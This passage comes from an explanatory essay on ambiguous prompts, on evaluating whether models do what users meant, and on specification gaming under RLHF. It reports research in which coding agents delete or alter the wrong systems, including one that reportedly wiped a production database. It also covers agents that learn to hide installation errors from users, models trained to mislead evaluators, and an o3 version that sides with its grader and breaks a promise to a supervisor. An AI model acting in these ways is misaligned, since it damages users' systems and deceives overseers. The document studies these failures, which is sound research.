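accuracy − a × (number of questions) − b × (number of words)

where a and b are the costs of each question and each word. One of their test questions is how many national basketball championships Louisville has, which could refer to the men's or the women's team. Giving both numbers adds only a few words, so it is probably better than asking. Answering the bee prompt with both a full article and full advice would give everyone several hundred words they didn't want. A long answer is also more of a burden on a small screen or when someone is listening to it.

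The researchers put the penalties a and b in the prompt so that a single model could adapt to different settings. The trained model adjusted to these penalties, including values it hadn't seen in training, but models that were only prompted with them did not, even when they reasoned step by step. Berant and colleagues leave open how to determine the penalties for a particular user.

Stating an assumption or offering several answers works only if the user can respond before a mistake does harm. An agent that acts on an unclear request may delete the wrong files before anyone reads what it assumed, so it should ask first.

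## Testing whether a model does what was meant

A model can only decide sensibly between asking for clarification and guessing if someone has measured how often its guesses are right. Measuring that requires knowing what users meant, which few test sets record. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers infer what users meant from the prompt, so if a labeler and InstructGPT misread a prompt in the same way, the response would have counted as correct.

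### Recording the intent first

A better test starts by having people type requests as they normally would. Before seeing any response, they note what they wanted, who it was for and which details mattered. For the bee prompt, someone might note that they wanted a 600-word article for a school magazine.

The team then writes several versions of each request. One includes everything in the note, and the others leave out the length, the audience or the verb "write". The complete version shows whether the model can do the task at all.

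Judges read the note alongside each response, without knowing which model wrote it, and choose one of four labels:

- **Intended:** the response carries out the intended task, even if it does so badly.
- **Misread:** it carries out a different task, such as giving advice on how to write the article.
- **Literal:** it satisfies the wording but not the purpose, like the advice to walk to the car wash.
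- **Justified question:** it asks about something the prompt left open that would change the response.

The team should report the rate of each label for each version of the prompts. It should also include plenty of clear requests and count needless questions, or a model that always asks for clarification will look better than it is.

Test designers can easily misjudge which details matter. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) describes a benchmark in which each user message reveals one more requirement, and a fixed rule labels the request underspecified until all the necessary ones have appeared. Eight people audited the conversations and found that some of the "necessary" requirements only confirmed what anyone would have assumed. A model that answered without waiting for them would have seemed to be guessing, even though it already had enough information. The researchers removed such requirements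 from the lists and dropped some conversations.

An overall preference score would hide most of the information in these labels. Suppose judges compare two models with the same rival, and a response that misreads the prompt always loses. Model C reads 95 percent of prompts correctly and wins 60 percent of the comparisons on the prompts it reads correctly. Model D reads only 76 percent correctly but writes better, so it wins 75 percent of the comparisons on the prompts it reads correctly. Both have an overall win rate of 57 percent, although model D misreads almost one prompt in four. Developers would need the labels to see that model D needs training or prompting that favors the right reading, and that model C needs to write better.

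### How much 200 prompts can show

Suppose judges find 16 misreadings in responses to 200 independent prompts, a rate of 8 percent. An approximate 95 percent interval is

0.08 ± 1.96 × √(0.08 × 0.92 / 200) = 0.08 ± 0.038

or roughly 4 to 12 percent. If a second model misreads 10 of another 200 prompts, its rate is 5 percent, but the difference of 3 points has a margin of about 5 points either way. The second model might be no better. Halving the margin takes four times as many prompts. Testing both models on the same prompts usually helps too, because some prompts are harder than others and both models then face the same ones.

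The prompts also have to be independent. Writing ten versions of each of 20 requests gives 200 responses, but if a model tends to read all ten versions of a request the same way, those responses contain little more information than 20 would. If it always does so, the confidence interval is about three times as wide as it would be with 200 independent responses. A team with a limited budget should collect more requests before it writes more versions of each.

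### Giving judges the missing context

Judges who don't know what a person wanted must rely on something else, often style. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) examined 3,580 queries from five sets used to test language models. GPT-4o classed 18 percent of them as missing essential information and 76 percent as open-ended, with some queries in both groups. Three models all classed the same 1,881 queries as needing more context.

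For those queries, the researchers had models write follow-up questions with several possible answers, then picked one answer to each. Someone asking whether coffee is good for them might have high blood pressure, for instance. The researchers compared three pairs of models under three conditions. This table gives the results for GPT-4o against Gemini 1.5 Flash, leaving out ties:

| Who saw the context | People: GPT-4o won | People: Gemini won | Model judges: GPT-4o won | Model judges: Gemini won |
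|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40% | 49% | 39% | 53% |
| Judges only | 41% | 51% | 54% | 46% |
| Judges and the competing models | 53% | 33% | 68% | 32% |

Showing people the context hardly changed which of two responses they preferred when both were written without it. They reversed their preference only when the models writing the responses also had the context. Model judges reversed theirs after seeing the context, even when the responses were written without it. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that model judges check each stated condition and so exaggerate small differences between responses. A team that uses a model as the judge should therefore compare a sample of the model's verdicts with human verdicts.

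The human results are less certain because each condition had only 100 examples per pair of models, which gives each win rate a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Context raised agreement among human judges in all six comparisons, but only one increase was statistically significant. Among model judges, all six increases were significant. With context, both human and model judges also cited style, tone or length less often as reasons for their choices, by 5 to 7 percentage points.

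This study used invented context, which gave every judge the same imaginary user. That makes their verdicts easier to compare, but it can't show whether a response suits the person who wrote the query. The team needs a note from that person to test this.

### Requirements nobody stated

A response can carry out the right task and still miss something the person took for granted. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three jobs: explaining code, advising travelers and describing products. A travel assistant, for example, should mention visa rules when a trip crosses a border. Each prompt stated only 10 of the 20 requirements for its job, and a program or a model checked the responses against all 20. In a sample, people agreed with the model's checks 95.6 percent of the time.

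Leaving a requirement out of the prompt lowered the rate at which models met it by 22.6 percent on average. Still, in 41.1 percent of cases, a model met an unstated requirement more than 98 percent of the time. Models were much better at guessing requirements about format (70.7 percent of cases) than requirements that apply only in certain situations, such as a warning about the weather (22.9 percent). Tests should therefore include some of those situations, because a model can seem to have understood a prompt until one arises.

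A model that correctly guesses an unstated requirement may also stop doing so after an update. Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3, and found that drops of more than 20 percent in how often a requirement was met were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones. One update made GPT-4o 48 percent less likely to produce text that was easy to skim, although the prompt had not changed. Teams should rerun the test after every update and include requirements the model currently meets without being told.

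Stating every requirement in a prompt can make a model follow each one less reliably. Models met 98.7 percent of requirements stated one at a time, but when a prompt stated 19 together, GPT-4o met an average of 85.0 percent and Llama 3.3 70B met 79.7 percent. For Llama, a program then searched for the best subset of requirements to state. This improved accuracy by 3.8 percent and shortened the prompts by more than 40 percent, partly by dropping requirements that the model already met without being told. Newer models may handle long lists better, which a team can check by testing the short and long prompts on the same requests.

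### Details that arrive over several turns

People often give the missing details later in the conversation, but this doesn't always correct the model's first reading. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) splits 600 complete instructions into smaller pieces. In one instruction, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. The simulated user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready, then supplies one fact at a time. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will give 3 hours. The right answer is 5, because 8 of the 20 snowballs he makes each hour melt.

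The researchers ran each instruction ten times in each of three forms: the original, the pieces listed together in one message, and the pieces spread over a conversation. They tested 15 models on six kinds of task, including writing code, querying databases and summarizing documents. With the pieces in one message, the models kept 95.1 percent of their original performance, so splitting the instructions had lost little information. With the pieces spread over a conversation, performance fell by an average of 39 percent.

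Most of this drop came from inconsistency. The models' scores on their best runs (the 90th percentile) fell by 16 percent, while the gap between their best and worst runs more than doubled, to about 50 points on a 100-point scale. The models tended to attempt a full answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then rely too much on that first attempt. In a smaller test of two models, spreading an instruction over just two messages was enough to cause the problem. Restating all the earlier details in every message raised GPT-4o's average from 59.1 to only 65.3, compared with 93.0 for the original instructions. Laban and colleagues advise users to gather all the details into one message and send it in a new conversation.

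*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the drop to a gap between what the user means and what the model infers, not to a lack of ability. The control with all the pieces in one message supports this explanation. So do the results of a training method from *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026), in which a model that sees the complete request teaches a copy of itself that sees only the conversation. After this training, models with 3 to 14 billion parameters recovered 92 to 100 percent of their performance on complete requests.

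Newer models have improved, at least in programming. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4 were at least 85 percent accurate in every multi-turn coding condition. Performance fell more in mathematics, database queries and tasks that use software tools. Across eight models, a clarification that didn't change the task lowered accuracy by 4.43 percentage points. When the user proposed a change and then rejected it, accuracy was 8.06 points lower than in a conversation where the task stayed the same. A multi-turn test should therefore include changes of mind, and the writer's note should record which request counts in the end.

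### Right once and right every time

Testing a model only once per question can also hide inconsistency when the model gets the whole question at once. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for most people, grouped into families of four close variants. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8 percent when a model had to be right on every try and every variant in a family.

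Some drop is unavoidable, since four independent tries, each with a 97 percent chance of success, would all succeed only 88.5 percent of the time. The researchers began each family with a question that at least one model in a calibration panel got wrong, so these figures don't estimate how often models fail in everyday use.

Most questions in *Humanity's First Exam* leave little doubt about what the person wants, and 73 percent of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception, so it doesn't directly test intent. But a team can use its method to do so by writing four natural phrasings of each request and recording the same intent for all four. A model that writes the article when asked for "an article about bees" but gives advice when asked for "bee article, school magazine" would get partial credit in an ordinary average, but it should fail a test of whether users can rely on it.

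### When the misreading is an action

Someone who wanted the bee article and got advice can see the mistake and ask again. An agent may already have sent an email or changed a file, and the user may not notice the mistake immediately, as She and colleagues note. The agent's later steps may also build on the error. In 2026, an agent at PocketOS, whose software car-rental businesses rely on, was reportedly working on a task in a test environment when it deleted the company's production database and its backups.

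Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, built UnderSpecBench to measure such mistakes. It has 69 families of software operations tasks, such as deleting old branches of code, rolling back a release or silencing an alert. The researchers based each family on a documented incident, a known vulnerability or the behavior of a real tool. Within a family, the environment and the correct action stay the same while the instruction varies in three ways:

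- **Intent:** four levels, from a fully stated action to vague wording
- **Target:** four levels, from a unique name to a phrase such as "the old one", which fits several objects
- **Consequences:** two levels, from a contained setting to a shared or production system where a mistake would affect others and be irreversible

Together these make 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 versions of each task, or 2,208 prompts. The agents worked in isolated containers without asking for permission before each step. Afterward, a program compared the state of the environment with a list of what should have changed and what should not. A safe success means that the agent performed the intended action and nothing more. A wrong target means that it acted on another object, and excessive scope means that it went beyond its authorized area or used a broader command than necessary. One run can involve both errors. The results,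 as percentages of all runs, were:

| Agent software and model | Safe success | Wrong target | Excessive scope | Either error | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8 | 15.8 | 26.0 | 27.9 | 38.3 |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3 | 20.3 | 31.0 | 32.2 | 10.5 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8 | 31.8 | 44.4 | 46.3 | 1.7 |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4 | 13.1 | 24.9 | 27.0 | 44.5 |
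| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5 | 24.3 | 31.4 | 32.6 | 31.8 |

A test that counted only completed tasks would rank DeepSeek-v4 first, though it also made the most errors. It acted in 83 percent of runs, while the two Claude agents acted in just under half. Among runs in which an agent acted, the error rate was between 55.8 and 67.8 percent for all five agents, with DeepSeek-v4 at the low end. DeepSeek-v4 did more damage mainly because it acted more often, which a team can see only by measuring both rates.

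Unclear targets reduced safe successes the most. When agents acted, they succeeded safely in 67.9 percent of runs if the target was uniquely named, but in 8.6 percent if it was least clear. Vague intent had a smaller effect, lowering that rate from 50.9 to 29.4 percent.

The 8.6 percent figure reflects the unclear instructions more than the agents' judgment. If "the old one" fits several objects, even a perfect reader may have to guess, and most guesses will be wrong. The right response is to ask, but UnderSpecBench can't count that as a safe success. For the least clear targets, a more useful measure is how often agents acted at all. They still acted in 59.5 percent of those runs, compared with 70.9 percent for the clearest targets.

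The severity of the consequences barely affected whether agents acted. They did so in 65.5 percent of runs when the setting was contained and 64.0 percent when it was shared or in production. The agents adjusted somewhat to how unclear the request was, but the earlier rule for when asking is worthwhile also depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

Whether an agent asked the user a question also depended on the software around the model. Codex-5.1-mini did so in 31.8 percent of runs under OpenAI's Codex but only 10.5 percent under OpenCode, where it more often stopped after a plan or a dry run. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking the user a more obvious option. A team should therefore test the whole product rather than the model alone.

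The researchers removed human approval, so these rates don't predict how often accidents happen in products that require it. Approval may not catch every error, since Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 93 percent of permission requests. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini are small models, and stronger ones may do better. The 2,208 prompts also come from only 69 families. For a safe success rate of 20 percent, the margin of error is somewhere between about 2 points, which assumes every prompt is independent, and about 9 points, which assumes all the versions in a family succeed or fail together.

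A team can run a smaller version of this test on its own agent, using copies of the systems the agent will work with. Judges should check what the agent changed as well as its final message. They can also record which of three errors described by She and colleagues the agent made: choosing the wrong tool, giving the right tool the wrong details, or settling on one of several possible readings without asking. Clearer tool descriptions might fix the first error, but an agent that makes the third needs to learn to ask. Users can help by naming the exact file, database or server they mean, which removes the kind of doubt that led to most of the wrong targets in UnderSpecBench.

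## What corrected misreadings show about specification failures

An agent that deletes the wrong branch of code because a user wrote "the old one" had too little information. A system can also fail when its objective is clear but isn't what its designers wanted. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, use that term for behavior that meets the letter of an objective but misses the intended outcome. In one example, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised the bottom face without stacking the blocks.

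Flipping the block satisfied the arm's reward to the letter, much as the advice to walk to the car wash satisfied the wording of a question. Language models now interpret most ordinary requests far less literally than the arm followed its reward. Some people see this as evidence that specifying what an AI system should do is easier than it once seemed. Others think it has little to do with the hard part of the problem.

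### Where a wish can get lost

Between what a user wants and the score that trains a model, information can go missing in three places:

- **The prompt gap** is the difference between what the user wants and what the prompt states.
- **The judgment gap** is the difference between what the user wants and what labelers prefer.
- **The reward gap** is the difference between what labelers prefer and what the reward model scores highly.

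The prompt "an article about bees" has a prompt gap because it doesn't specify the length, the audience or even whether the user wants an article written. A judgment gap occurs when hurried labelers prefer a polished how-to guide to the article. If careful labelers prefer the article but the reward model scores the guide higher, because the guide is longer or because the reward model barely uses the prompt, there is a reward gap.

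RLHF narrows the prompt gap in practice. The prompt is as incomplete as before, but the trained model fills in more of what people usually mean. RLHF also introduces the other two gaps, which exist only because training relies on labelers and a reward model. Even so, it is often better than writing a reward by hand. Designers who do that face a single gap between their wish and their program, but that gap can be wide, as it was with the Lego arm.

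People's judgments can also be wrong. In another example from Krakovna and colleagues, a simulated robot hand was trained on human feedback to grasp an object. It learned to hover between the object and the camera, which looked like grasping to the person watching. Even if the reward model had learned that person's preferences perfectly, it would have rewarded this behavior.

More human comparisons would bring a learned reward closer to evaluators' judgments, but they wouldn't fix the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object unless someone also moved the camera so that evaluators could see the mistake. Stronger optimization makes both problems more dangerous, so Krakovna and colleagues expect correct specification to matter more as algorithms improve.

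### The case for optimism

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that GPT-4 should have changed some minds about how hard specification is. He was addressing Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, all associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its pessimism about advanced AI.

Barnett's argument is about what MIRI called the value identification problem, which is to produce a function that can score any outcome roughly as people would. He distinguishes this from getting an AI to care about human values, and also from getting it to understand them, since an AI that understood them might lie about its judgments or withhold them. A solution has to produce scores that developers can see, so that they could use them as an objective.

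Barnett thought GPT-4 was already close to doing this. It usually gave a reasonable answer when asked whether an outcome was good or bad, and it generally did what he intended rather than what he literally said. He concluded that value identification was easier than MIRI had suggested, though he didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about human values.

To show what MIRI had expected, Barnett cited a 2017 talk in which Soares used a scene from *Fantasia*. Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom keeps pouring until the room floods. Soares called this "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI. Barnett didn't expect near-future AI systems to fail like this. Looking back a year later, he said people had imagined an AI that pursued a flawed goal to its logical extreme, whereas language models usually carry out instructions as the user meant them.

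For everyday requests, later evidence mostly supports him. Models still make literal mistakes, but few resemble the broom's. The models that recommended walking to the car wash gave too little weight to the purpose of the trip, and the coding agents that changed the wrong object often couldn't have known which one the user meant.

The closest match to the broom is the model that answered a question about a flower shop by repeating the required keywords in bold. Its training had rewarded it for passing checks, which this answer did. Soares explained the flood by saying that the broom's objective function left out other things Mickey cared about. The comparison with chatbots is weaker here because a prompt is an input to a system that training has already shaped, not an objective function. A model can therefore read prompts sensibly and still behave in ways that reflect what its reward left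 out.

### Understanding, specifying and caring

The main reply to Barnett was that understanding human values had never been the hard part. Soares recalled people arguing that an AI could of course "read wikipedia and stare at some humans" to learn about values, and that "the hard bit is in making it care". On this view, everyone should have expected a capable system like GPT-4 to give good answers, and those answers provide no evidence about its aims.

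Barnett agreed that MIRI had never expected advanced AI to lack understanding. He claimed instead that its researchers had thought both specifying values and making an AI care about them would be difficult. The record seems to support him. In 2016, for instance, Soares wrote that it would not be easy to extract preferences safely from a model of a person. Bensinger also acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to become so good with language before it could match people in science generally.

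Even if developers had a function that scored every outcome perfectly, they would still have to train a system to pursue high scores, and the system might learn a different aim that produced the same behavior during training.

Barnett also anticipated the objection that human-level judgment isn't good enough. He thought this standard was unreasonable and that MIRI's own essays hadn't used it. He is probably right about models that answer questions or carry out routine requests. The standard needs to be higher when a system searches for the plan a judge likes best. Suppose a judge is sensible about nearly all plans, but one plan in every 10,000 is terrible and gets its highest score. A system that proposes a single plan at random has a 0.01 percent chance of proposing a terrible one. A system that picks the highest-scoring of 10,000 independent plans has about a 63 percent chance of picking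 a terrible one. The judge is equally good in both cases, but the search makes its rare mistakes much more likely to determine which plan is chosen.

This is why good behavior today might not last under stronger optimization. The argument is about what could happen, and no one knows how many terrible plans a real judge would rate highly.

### What the essay about wishes claimed

Much of the dispute was about how to read Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. The essay describes a device called the Outcome Pump, which resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. In its example, your mother is trapped in a burning building. The device doesn't accept English, so you identify her with a photograph and ask for her to be as far as possible from the building's center. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air.

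If you rule out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Each further patch still allows other disasters, because you judge the outcome by many things, including her health, her state of mind, the harm to other people, and perhaps the life of the family dog. Yudkowsky concludes, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

In a note added to "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes" in May 2024, Yudkowsky objected to people citing the essay as proof that he had expected a superintelligence to have trouble understanding human values. He wrote that the essay is about how much information those values contain, which matters for what an AI would have to *want*. That is a fair reading, since the essay's Outcome Pump has no mind and so can't misunderstand anyone. But the essay also describes the difficulty of writing down a safe wish, and Barnett thought that part of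 the problem had become easier.

The device multiplies the probability of each outcome by the chance that time doesn't reset. The optimum for RLHF has the same form, with the starting model's probability multiplied by exp(r/β). Suppose that without the device there is a 1 in 100 chance that a firefighter carries your mother out, and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance that an explosion throws her out. If the explosion throws her so far that the chance of time not resetting is a million times higher than for the rescue, the explosion becomes 100 times as likely as the rescue.

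The device starts from whatever is physically possible, and its score doesn't depend on whether your mother survives. An RLHF-trained model instead starts from human writing and demonstrations, in which nobody responds to a request for rescue by blowing up the building, and its score comes from people who would rank that response last. Nobody has to list the disasters to avoid, which is good evidence that a complicated wish doesn't have to be written out by hand.

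The same formula shows how far this protection extends. For a response that starts out 10,000 times less likely than the ordinary one to draw level, its score must be higher by

β × log(10,000) ≈ 9.2β

That lead is 4.6 points when β is 0.5 but only 0.9 when β is 0.1. When the penalty is weak, even a modest error in the reward can make a strange response common.

### When judges see only part of what happened

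The optimistic argument depends on people recognizing bad outcomes. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a person who sees only part of what an AI did, forms a belief about the rest, and prefers whichever behavior seems better under that belief. RLHF treats these preferences as if the person had seen everything, so it rewards the AI for appearing to do well, even when it hasn't.

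Their main example is an agent installing software. After installing one package, the agent tries to install a second, CUDA. It can run the ordinary command, which reports any failure in a log, or add a short instruction that hides error messages. The user sees only the log. Both commands succeed equally often and produce the same message when they do, so the user sees a difference only when the installation fails.

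Take one of the settings the researchers tested. A reported failure costs 5 points, and a hidden failure costs 6 because the user also dislikes having errors hidden. Not trying costs nothing. When the log doesn't mention CUDA, the user can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried. Suppose the user thinks these are equally likely. The silent log then seems to cost

0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 0 = 3 points

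A reported failure carries a penalty of 5, so the user's comparisons train the agent to hide errors. The user is already quite suspicious here, but honest reporting would score better only if the user suspected a hidden failure more than five times in six.

More suspicion can cause a different problem. If the installation is very unlikely to succeed, the best choice may be not to try. But a user who suspects a hidden failure 90 percent of the time would see a silent log as a loss of 5.4 points, so the agent learns to make a pointless attempt and report that it failed.

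Lang and colleagues call the first outcome deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. In Filan's interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons, one of the researchers, compared them to his childhood chores. Sweeping dirt under the couch makes the house look cleaner than it is. Carrying a broom through the living room let his parents see that he really was working, but it took longer and got in the way of the television. Neither definition requires an intention to deceive. An agent can learn through trial and error to hide its mistakes if hiding them gets better ratings.

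The researchers prove that at least one of the two must occur whenever the behavior that looks best and the behavior that is best don't coincide. The central step is short. Let J be the average true value of a way of behaving, and J_obs the average value it appears to have. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which people overestimate its value, and E⁻ the average amount by which they underestimate it. Then

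J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻

Switching from the truly best behavior to the best-looking one raises J_obs and lowers J, so the left side goes up. The right side must go up too, so people overestimate more, underestimate less, or both.

The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and people who choose consistently given their beliefs. It also describes the best behavior under the learned reward, which real training may not reach. For example, an agent that never tries the instruction for hiding errors can't be rewarded for it. The result shows which behavior RLHF would favor in such a setting, but not how often models learn it.

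Training that accounts for what people can see helps in some cases. In four tests on these toy examples, standard RLHF never learned the best behavior, while a version given the user's beliefs learned it in three. In the other test, the comparisons didn't contain enough information to rule out hiding errors. A simpler improvement is to show judges more, such as the state of a computer before and after an agent's work, instead of relying on the agent's log.

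The user in the software example knows the goal but not what happened. A labeler who can't tell whether the writer of the bee prompt wanted an article has a different problem, because they can see the whole response but don't know part of the goal. Correcting the labeler's problem provides little evidence about the user's.

### Whether RLHF has taught models to mislead people

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested for the same effect with real people. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, a model wrote a program and evaluators had ten minutes to test it. The researchers knew the correct answers, so they could compare the evaluators' approval with correctness.

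Approval rose after reinforcement learning, but correctness hardly improved. The table also shows how often evaluators accepted a wrong response, using only the cases that the models got wrong both before and after training:

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong responses accepted before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained for the task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
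| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the programming task, the training reward was meant to imitate evaluators, who typically wrote two or three simple tests. It matched their verdicts about as well as they matched each other, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.63 respectively. Their verdicts correlated less with actual correctness, at 0.49, so the reward gap was small and the judgment gap was larger. One incorrect program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8 percent of the official ones. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 percent of the official tests, but its faults were easier to spot.

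These results now look much less reliable. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) reviewed the code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and very prone to reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing the task better. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims.

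The critics acknowledge that their experiments aren't comprehensive, and they repeated only one of the three settings. Still, they conclude that the study isn't very informative about how far ordinary RLHF leads models to mislead people, and that seems right. The figures in the table shouldn't be used as estimates of what happens in commercial assistants. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead, but how often models act on that incentive remains an open question.

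OpenAI's 2019 summarizer is a safer but milder example of a judgment gap. It copied whole sentences because labelers liked them, but those sentences were usually accurate, and nobody had to be fooled into liking them.

### When a model sides with its grader

A model can also correctly identify what the user wants and do something else. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on what it believes is rewarded by its grader, the process that scores its responses.

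Reward-seeking is hard to detect because aiming for a high score usually produces the same behavior as aiming to help. The researchers therefore set up a case where the two aims called for different behavior. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos, in which the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. They trained a second copy on documents with these preferences swapped. If both copies follow the grader, they write code in opposite styles.

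Describing the preferences in a prompt would have been easier, but a capable model might respond as if the description were false or the prompt were a test. The documents described only what each party preferred and never showed an AI acting on those preferences, so the model had no behavior to copy.

The researchers applied this method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions followed the grader's preferences more when these conflicted with what users or OpenAI's leadership wanted, or with fictional EU laws (a control). Behavior changed much less when the conflict didn't involve the grader, so it's unlikely that later versions had just become better at remembering the documents.

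A further experiment involved honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then either keep the promise or break it to finish a coding task. In one condition, the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and company leaders who wanted honesty. In the other, the two preferences were swapped:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | When the grader rewarded honesty |
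|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

When the grader rewarded finishing, the odds of breaking the promise were about twice as high for the early version and about 68 times as high for the late version. The late version's honesty in the second condition would have looked reassuring on its own, but it mostly disappeared when the grader's supposed preference changed.

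The comparison over time is stronger evidence than any single measurement. As a check, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of another model, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leaders. Their method usually identified whom each copy was trained to please, but on three of four tests the user-pleasing copy appeared to lean slightly toward the grader. A single result showing that a model sides with its grader could therefore be somewhat biased, but an increase measured with the same documents is harder to explain by that bias.

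The study covers a single training run and mostly short programming tasks, and the increase was weaker or uncertain on some of them. The documents involved an automatic code grader, not a reward model trained on people's comparisons. The results therefore don't show that RLHF makes chat assistants ignore their users, or that the released version of o3 would break its promises at these rates. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a model might pay attention to graders in coding tasks but to users' satisfaction in ordinary chat.

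The study does affect how much one can infer from good instruction following. If labelers prefer the bee article, a model whose goal is to help and a model whose goal is a high score will both write it, so even a perfect record on such prompts can't distinguish them. In one transcript the researchers chose as an illustration, a late version of o3 was asked for an odd number but could see that a grader rewarded even ones, and it disregarded the request. It had understood the instruction correctly, so better training on underspecified prompts wouldn't have helped.

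### How far each argument reaches

Barnett's evidence supports the conclusion that developers don't need a complete written account of human values before a model can act sensibly on a short request. They can rely on what the model has learned from human text and on people's ability to choose the better of two responses. So the complexity of human wishes doesn't by itself show that training will fail to convey them.

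This conclusion is safest for familiar requests whose results people can check. If human feedback mostly elicits abilities from pretraining, it also depends on pretraining text that shows what such requests usually mean. A model's correct interpretation of "an article about bees" doesn't establish that it will report a failed installation, because a grader can read the whole article but may see only a log of the installation. It also doesn't establish what the model would do if its grader and its user wanted different things.

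The pessimistic argument is also incomplete. Listing many ways a wish could go wrong doesn't show that a trained model is likely to choose any of them. The result on partial observation identifies behavior that training would reward, but a model that starts from honest demonstrations may seldom discover that behavior. People who say that getting a model to care was always the hard part have a consistent position, but they can't use the literal genie as evidence for it. They need evidence about what models pursue. The o3 experiment is some of the best available, although it comes from one run before any safety training.

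To test the disagreement more directly, researchers could train an agent with a well-checked version of RLHF on tasks where labelers see only a log but the researchers can inspect the whole system. They could weaken the KL penalty in steps and count hidden failures at each step. If hidden failures stayed rare while approval rose, Barnett's optimism would extend to some work that judges can't fully see. If hidden failures rose with approval, correct readings of ordinary prompts would be a poor guide to how such an agent behaves.
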